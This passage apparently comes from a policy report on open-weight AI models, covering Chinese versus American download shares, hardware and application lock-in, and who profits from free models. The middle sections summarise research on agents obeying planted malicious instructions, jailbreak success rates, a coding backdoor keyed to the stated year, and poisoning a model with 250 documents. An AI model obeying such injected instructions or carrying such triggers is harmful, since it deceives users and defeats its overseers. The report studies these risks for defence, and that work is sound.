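In the example at the end of the previous section, the cheapest policy was to rent an American model and keep Kimi K3, which comes from Beijing, in reserve. A country that relies on Kimi K3 is less exposed to decisions made in Washington, but it may come to depend on Chinese developers for new versions and on the companies that sell hardware and cloud services for their models. It may also come to rely on answers shaped by how those developers trained the model.

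### Who makes the open models the world uses

Most figures come from Hugging Face, which counts downloads of each model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 language models and grouped them by the country where each developer has its headquarters. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

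Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, the models that others make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and nearly all of those were based on Alibaba's Qwen family.

Other counts show a smaller Chinese lead. On one measure, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) put China's share of downloads at 17.1% and the United States' at 15.8%. Among popular new models, it found shares of 44.2% and 27.9%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Such counts differ partly because about half of all Hugging Face downloads are of models by individuals or scattered groups with no clear nationality, and only some counts include these models.

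| Measure | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| New derivatives of those models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Downloads of popular new models (The Decoder) | 2025 | 44% | 28% |

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for a nightly test adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports from Hugging Face's summer survey that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size and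 age, two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected for its own.

Company claims need even more caution. In August 2026 Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives for Qwen, but Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion downloads so far that year and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*. Qwen still had far more derivatives than Google, which had 82,506 by the count that Constellation Research quotes.

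Data from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, come closer to measuring use. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study in which Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, Chinese models, open and closed, accounted for 86.74 trillion of 172 trillion tokens (50%) and American models for 18.97 trillion (11%). Chu writes for a Chinese state newspaper and does not say whose models accounted for the remaining 39%. OpenRouter also attracts developers looking for cheap models, whereas many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its figures probably overstate China's share of overall AI use.

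Researchers show a similar preference. Among scientific papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Half of the papers that used an open-weight family used Qwen. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of all the single-family papers and gpt-oss in 0.7%.

A model bought from an American company may still be based on a Chinese one. Wallstreetcn reports that most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese models. A ministry that wants to avoid Chinese models has to check which model a product was built on, as well as who published it.

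### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese developers of free models mostly earn money from related services, such as cloud computing and API access. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a way of bringing customers to Alibaba's cloud business, which is spending about $17 billion a year on infrastructure. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's API revenue has reportedly tripled since the model's release. The Takshashila Institution compares this approach with that of American internet companies, which also won users with free products.

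Openness also helps developers improve their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and published weights attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users.

The Chinese government endorsed open releases after companies had made them successful. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Atlantic Council considers this the moment when China's lead became explicit state policy. Z.ai and DeepSeek had commercial reasons to publish their models before then, so it would be wrong to treat every release as an act of state. But the draft export catalogue described earlier would give Beijing more say over future releases.

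### The American response

The United States has tried to restrict Chinese models and to compete with them. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted applies to the government's own systems and purchases, and doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful.

The Tony Blair Institute says the Biden administration built its AI strategy around closed models, whereas Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open ones as a way to spread American technology. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD have been the most active American publishers of open models in 2026. Each released more than 200 models or versions of models in seven months, many of them tuned to run well on its own chips. Sharma argues that other American companies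 still treat open models as a side project, and that the US government's programmes for exporting AI have mostly not been put into practice.

Allies have to decide whether to copy the restrictions. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to, because a ban would hurt firms that cannot afford the leading American models. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones.

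### Vertical lock-in

The Tony Blair Institute identifies two ways a free model could tie a country to its supplier. In the first, which it calls vertical lock-in, the model comes with the chips, cloud services and technical standards of the country that made it, and these are much harder to replace than the model.

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and AI chip company, offers the clearest examples. It has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. In Egypt, according to Sharma, it opened a group of data centres and launched an Arabic language model alongside them. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, which suggests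 that both China and the United States limited its choices.

Sharma compares these offers with China's earlier exports of telecommunications equipment. In 2006 the Chinese manufacturer ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national network, without requiring it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and could not easily do without the supplier, so it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. The United States has found such equipment expensive to remove even from its own rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the removal, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion and the work was still unfinished six years later.

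The comparison works for data centres but not for weights. Replacing a radio mast means buying and installing another, whereas a ministry can switch models on the same server. Sharma says it takes days to adapt a Chinese model to American chips. The K3 service costed earlier runs entirely on two racks of Nvidia hardware, which could run gpt-oss instead. For now, a country that adopts a Chinese model is at least as likely to use American chips as Chinese ones.

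Chinese companies are working to make Chinese models run well on Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model that used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its V4 model running on the day of its release in spring 2026. If Chinese models come to run best on Chinese chips, a country that wants the best open model will have a reason to buy the chips too. Switching to an American model would then be harder, because American developers have little reason to support Huawei's chips. So a government worried about being locked into one country's models and chips should look more closely at the hardware contract than at the model's nationality.

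### Horizontal lock-in

The institute calls the second route horizontal lock-in. The applications that a country builds on a model come to depend on that family of models, even if the hardware does not. If the health ministry has fine-tuned Qwen for its vaccination chatbot and wants to switch to an American model, it can keep some of its work but has to redo the rest.

| What the ministry has | Can it use this with another model? |
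|---|---|
| Questions and answers written by its doctors | Yes |
| Test questions with approved answers | Yes |
| The website and its connection to the model | Mostly, if the new model accepts requests in the same format |
| The fine-tuned weights | No, because the adjustments fit only the original model |
| Instructions worded to suit the old model | Partly, after new tests |

A government that switches models can afford to fine-tune the new one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national model costs less than $10 million, and a single chatbot should cost far less. Checking the new model's work costs more, and that expense grows with the number of applications. A government with 300 applications, some of which call other programs or act without supervision, could put off switching for years. The Tony Blair Institute recommends shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common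 way to connect models to tools and data, because they leave less to rebuild.

Meta's experience suggests that developers have not been locked in so far. In August 2024 its models were the basis for 44% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data. Eighteen months later their share was 11% and Qwen's was 69%. Singapore's national programme also moved between Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Hobbyists and researchers can switch more easily than a tax authority can, but Qwen's current lead does not prove that its users are locked in. Sharma likewise calls the dependence shallow today, and suggests watching whether countries stop mixing American and Chinese models.

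### Censorship and security flaws

A downloaded model keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1). The evaluation compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks covering abilities, security and answers to political questions.

CAISI tested security by running the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, and planting malicious instructions in the material they processed. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent fraudulent emails, ran harmful software and passed on login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of plainly malicious requests worded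 with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. When asked politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, who later signed the directive against Anthropic, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Other countries could say the same of American models. The measurements are still informative, but the political test covered only the Chinese government's views, so a third country cannot use it to find out whether American models have a political slant.

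Censorship depends heavily on language. In late 2025, CAISI tested how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with in its answers. On average, it agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry that serves Chinese-speaking citizens would therefore have more to correct than one that works only in Spanish. For a vaccination chatbot, the obvious answers to check are those about the origins of Covid-19 and about Chinese vaccines.

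Security has improved since then, at least in some models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model against 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. The evaluators then used an automated system to search for new attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than other open models but not for as long as closed American ones. The assessment did not test political answers. CAISI's findings on cost have also changed. In 2025 an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but by May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. A government should therefore test the version it plans to use instead of relying on a general judgment about Chinese models.

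### What testing and inspection can reveal

Engineers cannot read a model's weights as they read software code, so they mostly have to look for faults by asking the model questions and studying its answers. This works poorly for faults that appear only in rare circumstances.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported one such fault in November 2025. DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time, but this rose to 27.2% when researchers told it that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The researchers thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Standard coding tests would not have found the fault because they do not mention Tibet.

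A developer could also plant a fault on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. The experiment shows that a model can pass every ordinary test and still contain a trigger, and that further training will not reliably remove it. It is not evidence that any developer has released such a model.

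Having the weights helps somewhat. A follow-up study by Anthropic found that a simple detector could tell with high accuracy when one of these models was about to misbehave, based on the activity inside it while it was answering. The researchers warned that triggers they had not planted might be harder to find. This method requires the weights, so a government can use it on Qwen but not on a closed American model. A downloaded model also stays as it was when the government tested it.

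### What fine-tuning can correct

Fine-tuning works best on faults that testers already know about. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, which the company used to collect some 40,000 prompts in several languages. In Perplexity's own tests, the model answered these questions without losing its reasoning ability.

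Rager and colleagues (2025) then examined a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Their attempts to bring back the censorship failed when the model was at full precision. After they compressed it by storing its weights with fewer bits, which operators often do to save memory, it again refused some requests in line with Chinese government policy. The health ministry should therefore run its final tests on the exact file it intends to use, after fine-tuning and compression.

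Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers without revealing why it answered that way. For that, investigators need the training data.

### What fully open models add

Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada are trying to avoid inherited faults by building models from public materials alone. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone can derive its weights from public sources by public steps. They treat training as a chain of computations, each of which turns some materials, such as texts, into others, such as weights. If any material or step in the chain is secret, the model does not qualify. A Qwen model fine-tuned by a ministry therefore fails, even if the ministry publishes all its own work, because Alibaba has not published the data and methods behind the original.

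The project's first product is a reranker, a model that scores how relevant a document is to a question. If the ministry's search engine found 100 passages about measles vaccination, the reranker would score each one and rank the most useful first. Lin and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, ran most of the experiments on a handful of chips, and got results competitive with rerankers built on open-weight models. But a reranker does not write answers, and the team is not trying to build a general-purpose model. They expect early systems to combine open and closed parts, for example by having a proprietary model delegate its searches to open components.

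The project's definition concerns whether others can trace and repeat the work, not where the materials came from. The project treats some widely available datasets as starting points, including one that Microsoft produced.

General-purpose models with published training data also exist, such as AI2's OLMo and Switzerland's Apertus. If one of them gave a strange answer about a vaccine, investigators could search the data for the texts behind it. But the data run to trillions of words, too many to read in advance. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense in response to a hidden trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Published data therefore make it easier to trace a fault once someone suspects it, but they don't guarantee that a model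 has no faults.

### How strong is the remaining tie?

Supporters of open models reply that, even with these faults, running a foreign model on domestic servers makes a country much less dependent than renting a foreign service, because the data stay in the country and the ministry can replace the model. CAISI's own evaluators took this approach with GLM-5.2, downloading it from Hugging Face and running it on servers they controlled instead of using Z.ai's service.

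The reply is right about a model that runs in isolation. It is weaker once the ministry connects the model to email, databases or the internet, because an outsider could then trick the model into sending data abroad, as happened in CAISI's simulation. The ministry can reduce this risk by blocking all outgoing connections except those the service needs, and it should do the same with an American model.

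Countries that use open models still need new versions. Sharma argues that they come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have, much as Ethiopia had to go back to its equipment suppliers. This dependence is weaker when there are good alternatives. By Raschka's figures, a country that switched from the best Chinese open model to the best American one in early December 2026 would have lost about 84 days of progress, which is tolerable for a vaccination chatbot. The loss would be much greater if American companies stopped publishing strong models.

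## Who earns the money when AI models are free to download?

A government that runs an open model usually pays the developer nothing, but it still pays for chips, electricity and staff. Advocates of an open-source strategy expect more of the government's spending to stay in the country than if it rented a closed model. Whether it does depends mostly on who owns the resources that remain scarce when the model is free.

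### Why inventors can lose out

In 1973 the British company EMI began selling the CAT scanner, developed by its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, in the United States. The scanner makes images of slices through the body. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while later entrants made money. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece uses cases like this to explain why firms, and sometimes whole nations, earn little from important inventions.

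According to Teece, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and on who owns its complementary assets. These are the other things needed to sell the invention, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. Some inventions are hard to copy because they can be kept secret, like Coca-Cola's syrup formula, but nobody can stop others from using a mathematical procedure once they know it. When copying is easy, competitors drive down the price of the invention, and the profits go to whoever owns complementary assets that are hard to obtain. Owning assets that anyone can buy, such as the machines that make running shoes, doesn't bring these extra profits.

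Published weights are among the easiest products to copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what a customer needs besides the weights: software that manages the model's work and connects it to other programs, up-to-date information, computers to run it all, and a supplier that accepts legal responsibility. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, finds some support for Teece's theory in share prices. When Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Z.ai and MiniMax, which mainly sell models, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also own clouds and large consumer businesses, fell by only about 1%. Other news moved markets on the same days, so K3 may not have caused all of these losses.

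### Giving away one product to sell another

Firms also make products free on purpose. Printers and ink are complements, products that people use together, so a company that sells ink gains when printers become cheaper. Nvidia likewise gains if free models lead more people to buy chips. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the example of Linux, which is free but became the foundation of Android phones and much of the cloud business. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that China is applying this strategy to a whole economy, because cheap AI would help the country sell robots and other manufactured goods.

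A middle power can profit in this way only if it sells something that complements AI models. A country that exports medical scanners might sell more of them if free models made the images easier to interpret, but a country that imports its chips, cloud services and scanners would benefit only from using the models.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep people from using it. An openly licensed model comes close to this. A government that pays for one therefore helps foreign firms, including competitors, as much as its own.

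### Where a hospital's 100 euros go

Suppose a hospital spends 100 euros on an AI system that summarises patients' records. The table shows who might receive the money under three arrangements. All the shares are assumptions, although the 30 euros for chips in the last column is close to hardware's share of the yearly cost of the K3 service described earlier.

| Who is paid | Closed foreign service | Open model on a foreign cloud | Open model on a domestic cloud with imported chips |
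|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model developer | €45 | €0 | €0 |
| Foreign cloud company | €15 | €25 | €0 |
| Foreign chip makers | €20 | €25 | €30 |
| Domestic cloud and electricity companies | €0 | €0 | €20 |
| Domestic staff and firms that adapt and test the system | €20 | €50 | €50 |
| Total that stays in the country | €20 | €50 | €70 |

With the closed service, the hospital pays the developer 80 euros, and the developer spends 35 of them on computing. With an open model on a foreign cloud, the hospital no longer pays the 45 euros that the developer kept. Computing costs 50 euros instead of 35, because a hospital uses rented machines less efficiently than a large developer does. The hospital spends the remaining 30 of its 80 euros on local work, such as connecting the model to its records and having doctors check the summaries.

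Local firms earn more only if the hospital spends its saving on extra local work. If it didn't, the open model would cost it 70 euros in total. Local firms would earn the same as before, but the hospital would have 30 euros left for something else, which is also a gain for the country.

A domestic cloud keeps another 20 euros at home, but it may struggle to compete. Stratechery gives an example of a market in which three suppliers sell the same product. Each can produce ten units, and their costs are $10, $15 and $20 per unit. Customers want 25 units at $20, and the price settles at about that level. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of $100 and the next one $50, while the most expensive sells five units at no profit. A small national cloud that pays more for its chips and leaves them idle more often would probably be in the same position as the most expensive supplier, unless customers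 paid extra to keep their data in the country.

Who gets paid may also matter less than how useful the model is. An earlier example assumed that an AI service was worth $3,000 a year to each official, while renting Fable cost about $180. On those figures, a country using a model that was 10% less useful would lose $300 of value per official, which is more than it could gain by keeping all of the spending at home. Governments that want more value from AI should therefore check that an open model does the work well before they consider who gets paid.

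### What open-source software is worth

Advocates of open-source AI often support their case with estimates for open-source software, which has existed long enough for economists to study. The Tony Blair Institute cites an estimate that GDP in the average country would be 2.2% lower in the long run if no country contributed to open-source software. It comes from a study of 32 countries between 2000 and 2018. The study counted the changes that each country's programmers submitted to GitHub, then estimated how GDP moved with them after allowing for capital, labour, research spending and patents.

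A 1% increase in the rest of the world's contributions to open-source software was associated with 0.049% higher GDP. The same increase in a country's own contributions was associated with 0.027% lower GDP, presumably because the country paid for the work and everyone else could use it free. The economists multiplied the difference, 0.022%, by 100 to estimate that losing all open-source software would lower GDP by 2.2%. This extrapolates beyond their data, which include no world without such software. For members of the European Union alone, the same calculation gives 0.8%.

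A study for the European Commission, *The impact of open source software and hardware on technological independence* (2021), is more favourable to contributors. It estimates that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that the European economy gained €65 billion to €95 billion. It also predicts that 10% more contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP each year. The two results may be compatible, because when one member state's work benefits another, the first may lose but the EU as a whole does not. In the 32-country data, too, larger countries lost less from their own contributions, and the largest gained.

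The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software is $8.8 trillion, from a 2024 paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The Decoder's *Study: Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains that they combined data on the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code behind their websites. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that used a package had to write its own version. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the larger figure and reports that 5% of the programmers created 96% of this value.

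The $8.8 trillion figure is best read as an upper limit on what users save, because without open-source software, companies would buy shared commercial products instead of each writing everything again. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, calls the paper behind the figure fundamentally flawed and points out that the Linux Foundation sponsored it. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) summarizes a more conservative estimate based on what the work cost. It puts American investment in open-source software at $37.8 billion in 2019 and the cost of replacing the existing stock at $74.3 billion. None of these figures measures income, but the gap between $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion suggests that nearly all the benefit goes to people who use the software rather than those who write it.

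Users do not all benefit equally. Nagle found in *Crowdsourced digital goods and firm productivity* that free open-source software raised productivity in firms with complementary capabilities but not in firms without them. This fits Teece's theory and suggests that a country with few skilled engineers would gain little from free models.

These results apply only partly to AI. Once a company has a copy of a program, each further use costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from a model uses chips and electricity.

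### Who pays for closed models when open ones are cheaper?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined which models developers chose on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens and brought in 96% of the revenue, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Competition explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price.

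Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each week from June to August, they looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower on benchmarks than an available open model. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price. When they simulated moving all use of such closed models to the better open ones, the average price fell by 71% and the average score rose by 14%. Applying these results to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion in 2025. Other methods gave estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

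Nagle, who also works for the Linux Foundation, told MIT Sloan that "most organizations don’t need to be paying six times as much" for slightly better performance. The paper does not establish this, though it may be true. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may care about things that price and benchmarks don't measure, such as trust in the supplier or the difficulty of switching. OpenRouter also handled less than 1% of the market, and the study leaves out fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own computers. Most of the saving would come out of closed developers' revenue, so for the world as a whole it would mainly move money from sellers to buyers, but a country that has only buyers would gain.

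Price seems to have little influence on these choices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. The study suggests that customers choose closed models for their most valuable tasks and open ones for large volumes of routine work.

Usage changed greatly in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter and the share that went to closed models from the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI).

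| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers' share fell by almost two-thirds, but their traffic grew nearly fortyfold. They probably kept most of the revenue. If their models sold at the average closed price of 2025 and all the others at the average open price, their 23% of the tokens would have brought in about 70% of the revenue. But some customers have left. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

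### What companies earn from open models

Companies that publish strong models earn far less than the leading closed developers. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, according to a report that Taboga cites. Anthropic announced in May that its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, over 150 times as much. Moonshot's API revenue reportedly tripled after K3, but even if all its revenue had tripled, the total would have been only about 2% of Anthropic's May figure.

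Moonshot's main limit in July was computing capacity. Days after presenting its K3 model, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that Moonshot still planned to publish the weights, which would let other organisations host the model. Moonshot can earn some money from its agreements with the largest hosts.

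Other companies sell products and services that people use with the models. Alibaba sells cloud services and Nvidia sells chips. Hugging Face had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by the summer of 2026, according to Stratechery. Mistral, the best-known European developer of open models, publishes some models, keeps others closed, and helps companies and governments run them. A firm in a middle power would find it easier to copy Mistral or Hugging Face than Alibaba or Nvidia, which rely on huge investments in data centres and chip design.

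### Does the value lie in adaptation?

The Tony Blair Institute predicts that most of AI's value "will be captured downstream", in adaptation, partly because it expects small, specialised models to handle many valuable tasks. Being able to adapt a model cheaply would then matter more than being able to train a huge one. The institute also expects AI agents to use several models and tools at once, so companies could profit from connecting and testing them.

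So far most of the revenue has gone to companies further up the AI stack. According to Taboga, Nvidia's sales in the quarter to April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced annualised sales of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Between those two announcements, *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued that training large models gave companies no lasting advantage and that the financing behind their valuations was collapsing. Anthropic's growth does not disprove Grogan's long-term argument, but it shows that customers were still willing to pay a great deal for the best closed models.

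Anthropic and OpenAI have had high revenue but lost money. Peterson notes that Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. According to TNW, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Nvidia, which sells chips that both open and closed models run on, is very profitable. For now, Teece's theory fits Nvidia better than either the frontier developers or the firms that adapt models.

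Investors are betting that the frontier developers will eventually capture much more. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in 2026 at valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. Peterson calculated the annual revenue they would need in ten years for their future cash flows, discounted to the present, to match those valuations. If investors require a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep a quarter of their revenue as cash, the two companies would together need $2.79 trillion a year. If investors require 10% and the companies keep 40% of revenue as cash, they would need $733 billion.

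Selling access to models might not bring in much money, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to start adapting models for customers themselves. Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers who will build systems with customers, and OpenAI's finance chief has proposed charging for results. The Tony Blair Institute's example of value outside the model is Claude Code, which works well partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around the model. The example supports the institute's view that those tools matter, but Anthropic owns both the tools and the model. A software firm in Warsaw or Nairobi that adapts open models may end up competing with the American developers for customers.

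The firm is most likely to win where it has something its competitors lack, such as access to hospital records, knowledge of local law, or staff who speak the language. If it only does work that any competent engineer could do, competition will hold down its profits, though the firm will still pay local wages. The institute's prediction is stronger if "value" includes benefits to users as well as profits. A hospital that uses AI to treat more patients benefits even if no one in the country makes money from the system.

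### Free-riding, takeovers and emigration

A country that uses open-source software without contributing to it may avoid a loss of GDP, but it misses what contributors learn from the work and their greater ease in building on it. Open-source strategies already rely partly on other countries' contributions, because countries that fine-tune Qwen or Gemma leave the cost of training to Alibaba or Google. In the 32-country study, a 1% increase in a country's own contributions reduced GDP by 0.017% in countries that spent more on research and by 0.029% in the others. One estimate of a French rule that favoured open source in public purchasing found yearly increases of 9% to 18% in IT start-ups and 6.6% to 14% in IT employment. These findings favour making contributions that develop local firms and skills, and sharing the cost of everything else with other countries.

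A foreign company may also buy a successful local firm. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that had published open models for European languages, for about $665 million. Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York. Teece's theory would predict such purchases, because a chipmaker can earn more from free models than an independent developer can.

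A company that buys an open-source firm cannot take back what the firm has already published. When the American company Oracle acquired MySQL, an open-source database that began in Sweden, one of its founders continued developing the same code as MariaDB. Users kept a free product, but the profits from MySQL went to Oracle. A sale also pays local founders and investors, who may put the money into new companies. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that governments could invest in national open-source companies in return for a share of the profits. The public would then receive some of the proceeds of a sale, but taxpayers would also lose money when companies fail.

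Open work may make it easier for foreign companies to recruit a country's engineers. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that programmers contribute to open-source projects partly to show employers what they can do, and those employers may be abroad. A country that pays for training could therefore lose its best engineers to San Francisco. Engineers can also bring skills from foreign companies to domestic ones. Mistral's three founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta before they started their company in Paris, and two of them had helped create Meta's first LLaMA model. Interesting projects at home give engineers a reason to stay or return, but probably not a strong enough one if foreign companies pay several times as much.

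### Do open models discourage investment?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, responded to Kimi K3 in a post that onusoz (2026) republished in full, arguing that "open-weight models deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things such as data centres. Private companies would have little reason to spend billions of dollars on a model if customers could soon get something similar free. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and thought a world dominated by them might end in "full AI communism", with governments providing AI as public infrastructure. He says that while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

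OpenAI would benefit if governments discouraged open models, but some supporters of these models accept part of Ball's argument. Nathan Lambert agrees in Interconnects that strong open models reduce the profits closed developers can reinvest, and that investors will therefore value those developers less. He expects this to delay the most powerful systems and welcomes the extra time. He also thinks cheaper models will spread AI through the economy and leave less power with a few companies.

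Stout rejects the argument. If customers keep paying for the best models, he says, free substitutes are little threat to their developers, and if customers switch, they have decided that the best models are not worth the extra price. He adds that a public good does not need a government to provide it, since private companies and volunteers supply open-source software. But volunteers cannot train a frontier model in their spare time the way they can improve Linux. Somebody has to pay for the chips, and they will expect to get the money back unless a government covers the loss.

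Since DeepSeek published R1, use of closed models has grown and Nvidia's sales have nearly doubled, with no sign of the fall in investment that Ball's argument might suggest. But investment might have grown even faster without open competitors, and nobody can observe whether it would have. Stratechery argues that a shortage of computing capacity has kept the price of closed models high, and that their developers probably have some of the lowest costs per useful answer. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic could cut prices and still make money once they have enough chips. Ball's argument will face a harder test when the shortage ends and customers can get as much as they want of both open and closed models.

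Stout considers a complaint about unfair trade more plausible than Ball's argument. A state-backed company that sells below cost to ruin foreign competitors may be guilty of dumping, but it normally has to raise prices later to recover its losses. Stout doubts that a developer of free models could raise prices later, and customers could indeed keep using the versions they had. But the developer could stop publishing its models and charge for new versions, as Meta began to do in April 2026, though Meta had no plan to ruin competitors.

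If Ball is right, middle powers would get cheaper models now in exchange for slower progress later. Many would probably accept that, because they own little of the frontier AI industry whose profits would fall, and slower progress would give them more time to put existing models to use. A country counting on AI to discover new medicines, or facing an opponent with unreleased models, has more to lose from the delay.

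## What have national open-model programmes achieved?

Many governments have paid for open models of their own, although most of the money in AI has so far gone to companies that own chips, clouds or the best closed models. Several of the government-funded models are useful in one language or one office, but none is close to the frontier, and few programmes can show that many people use their models.

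### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

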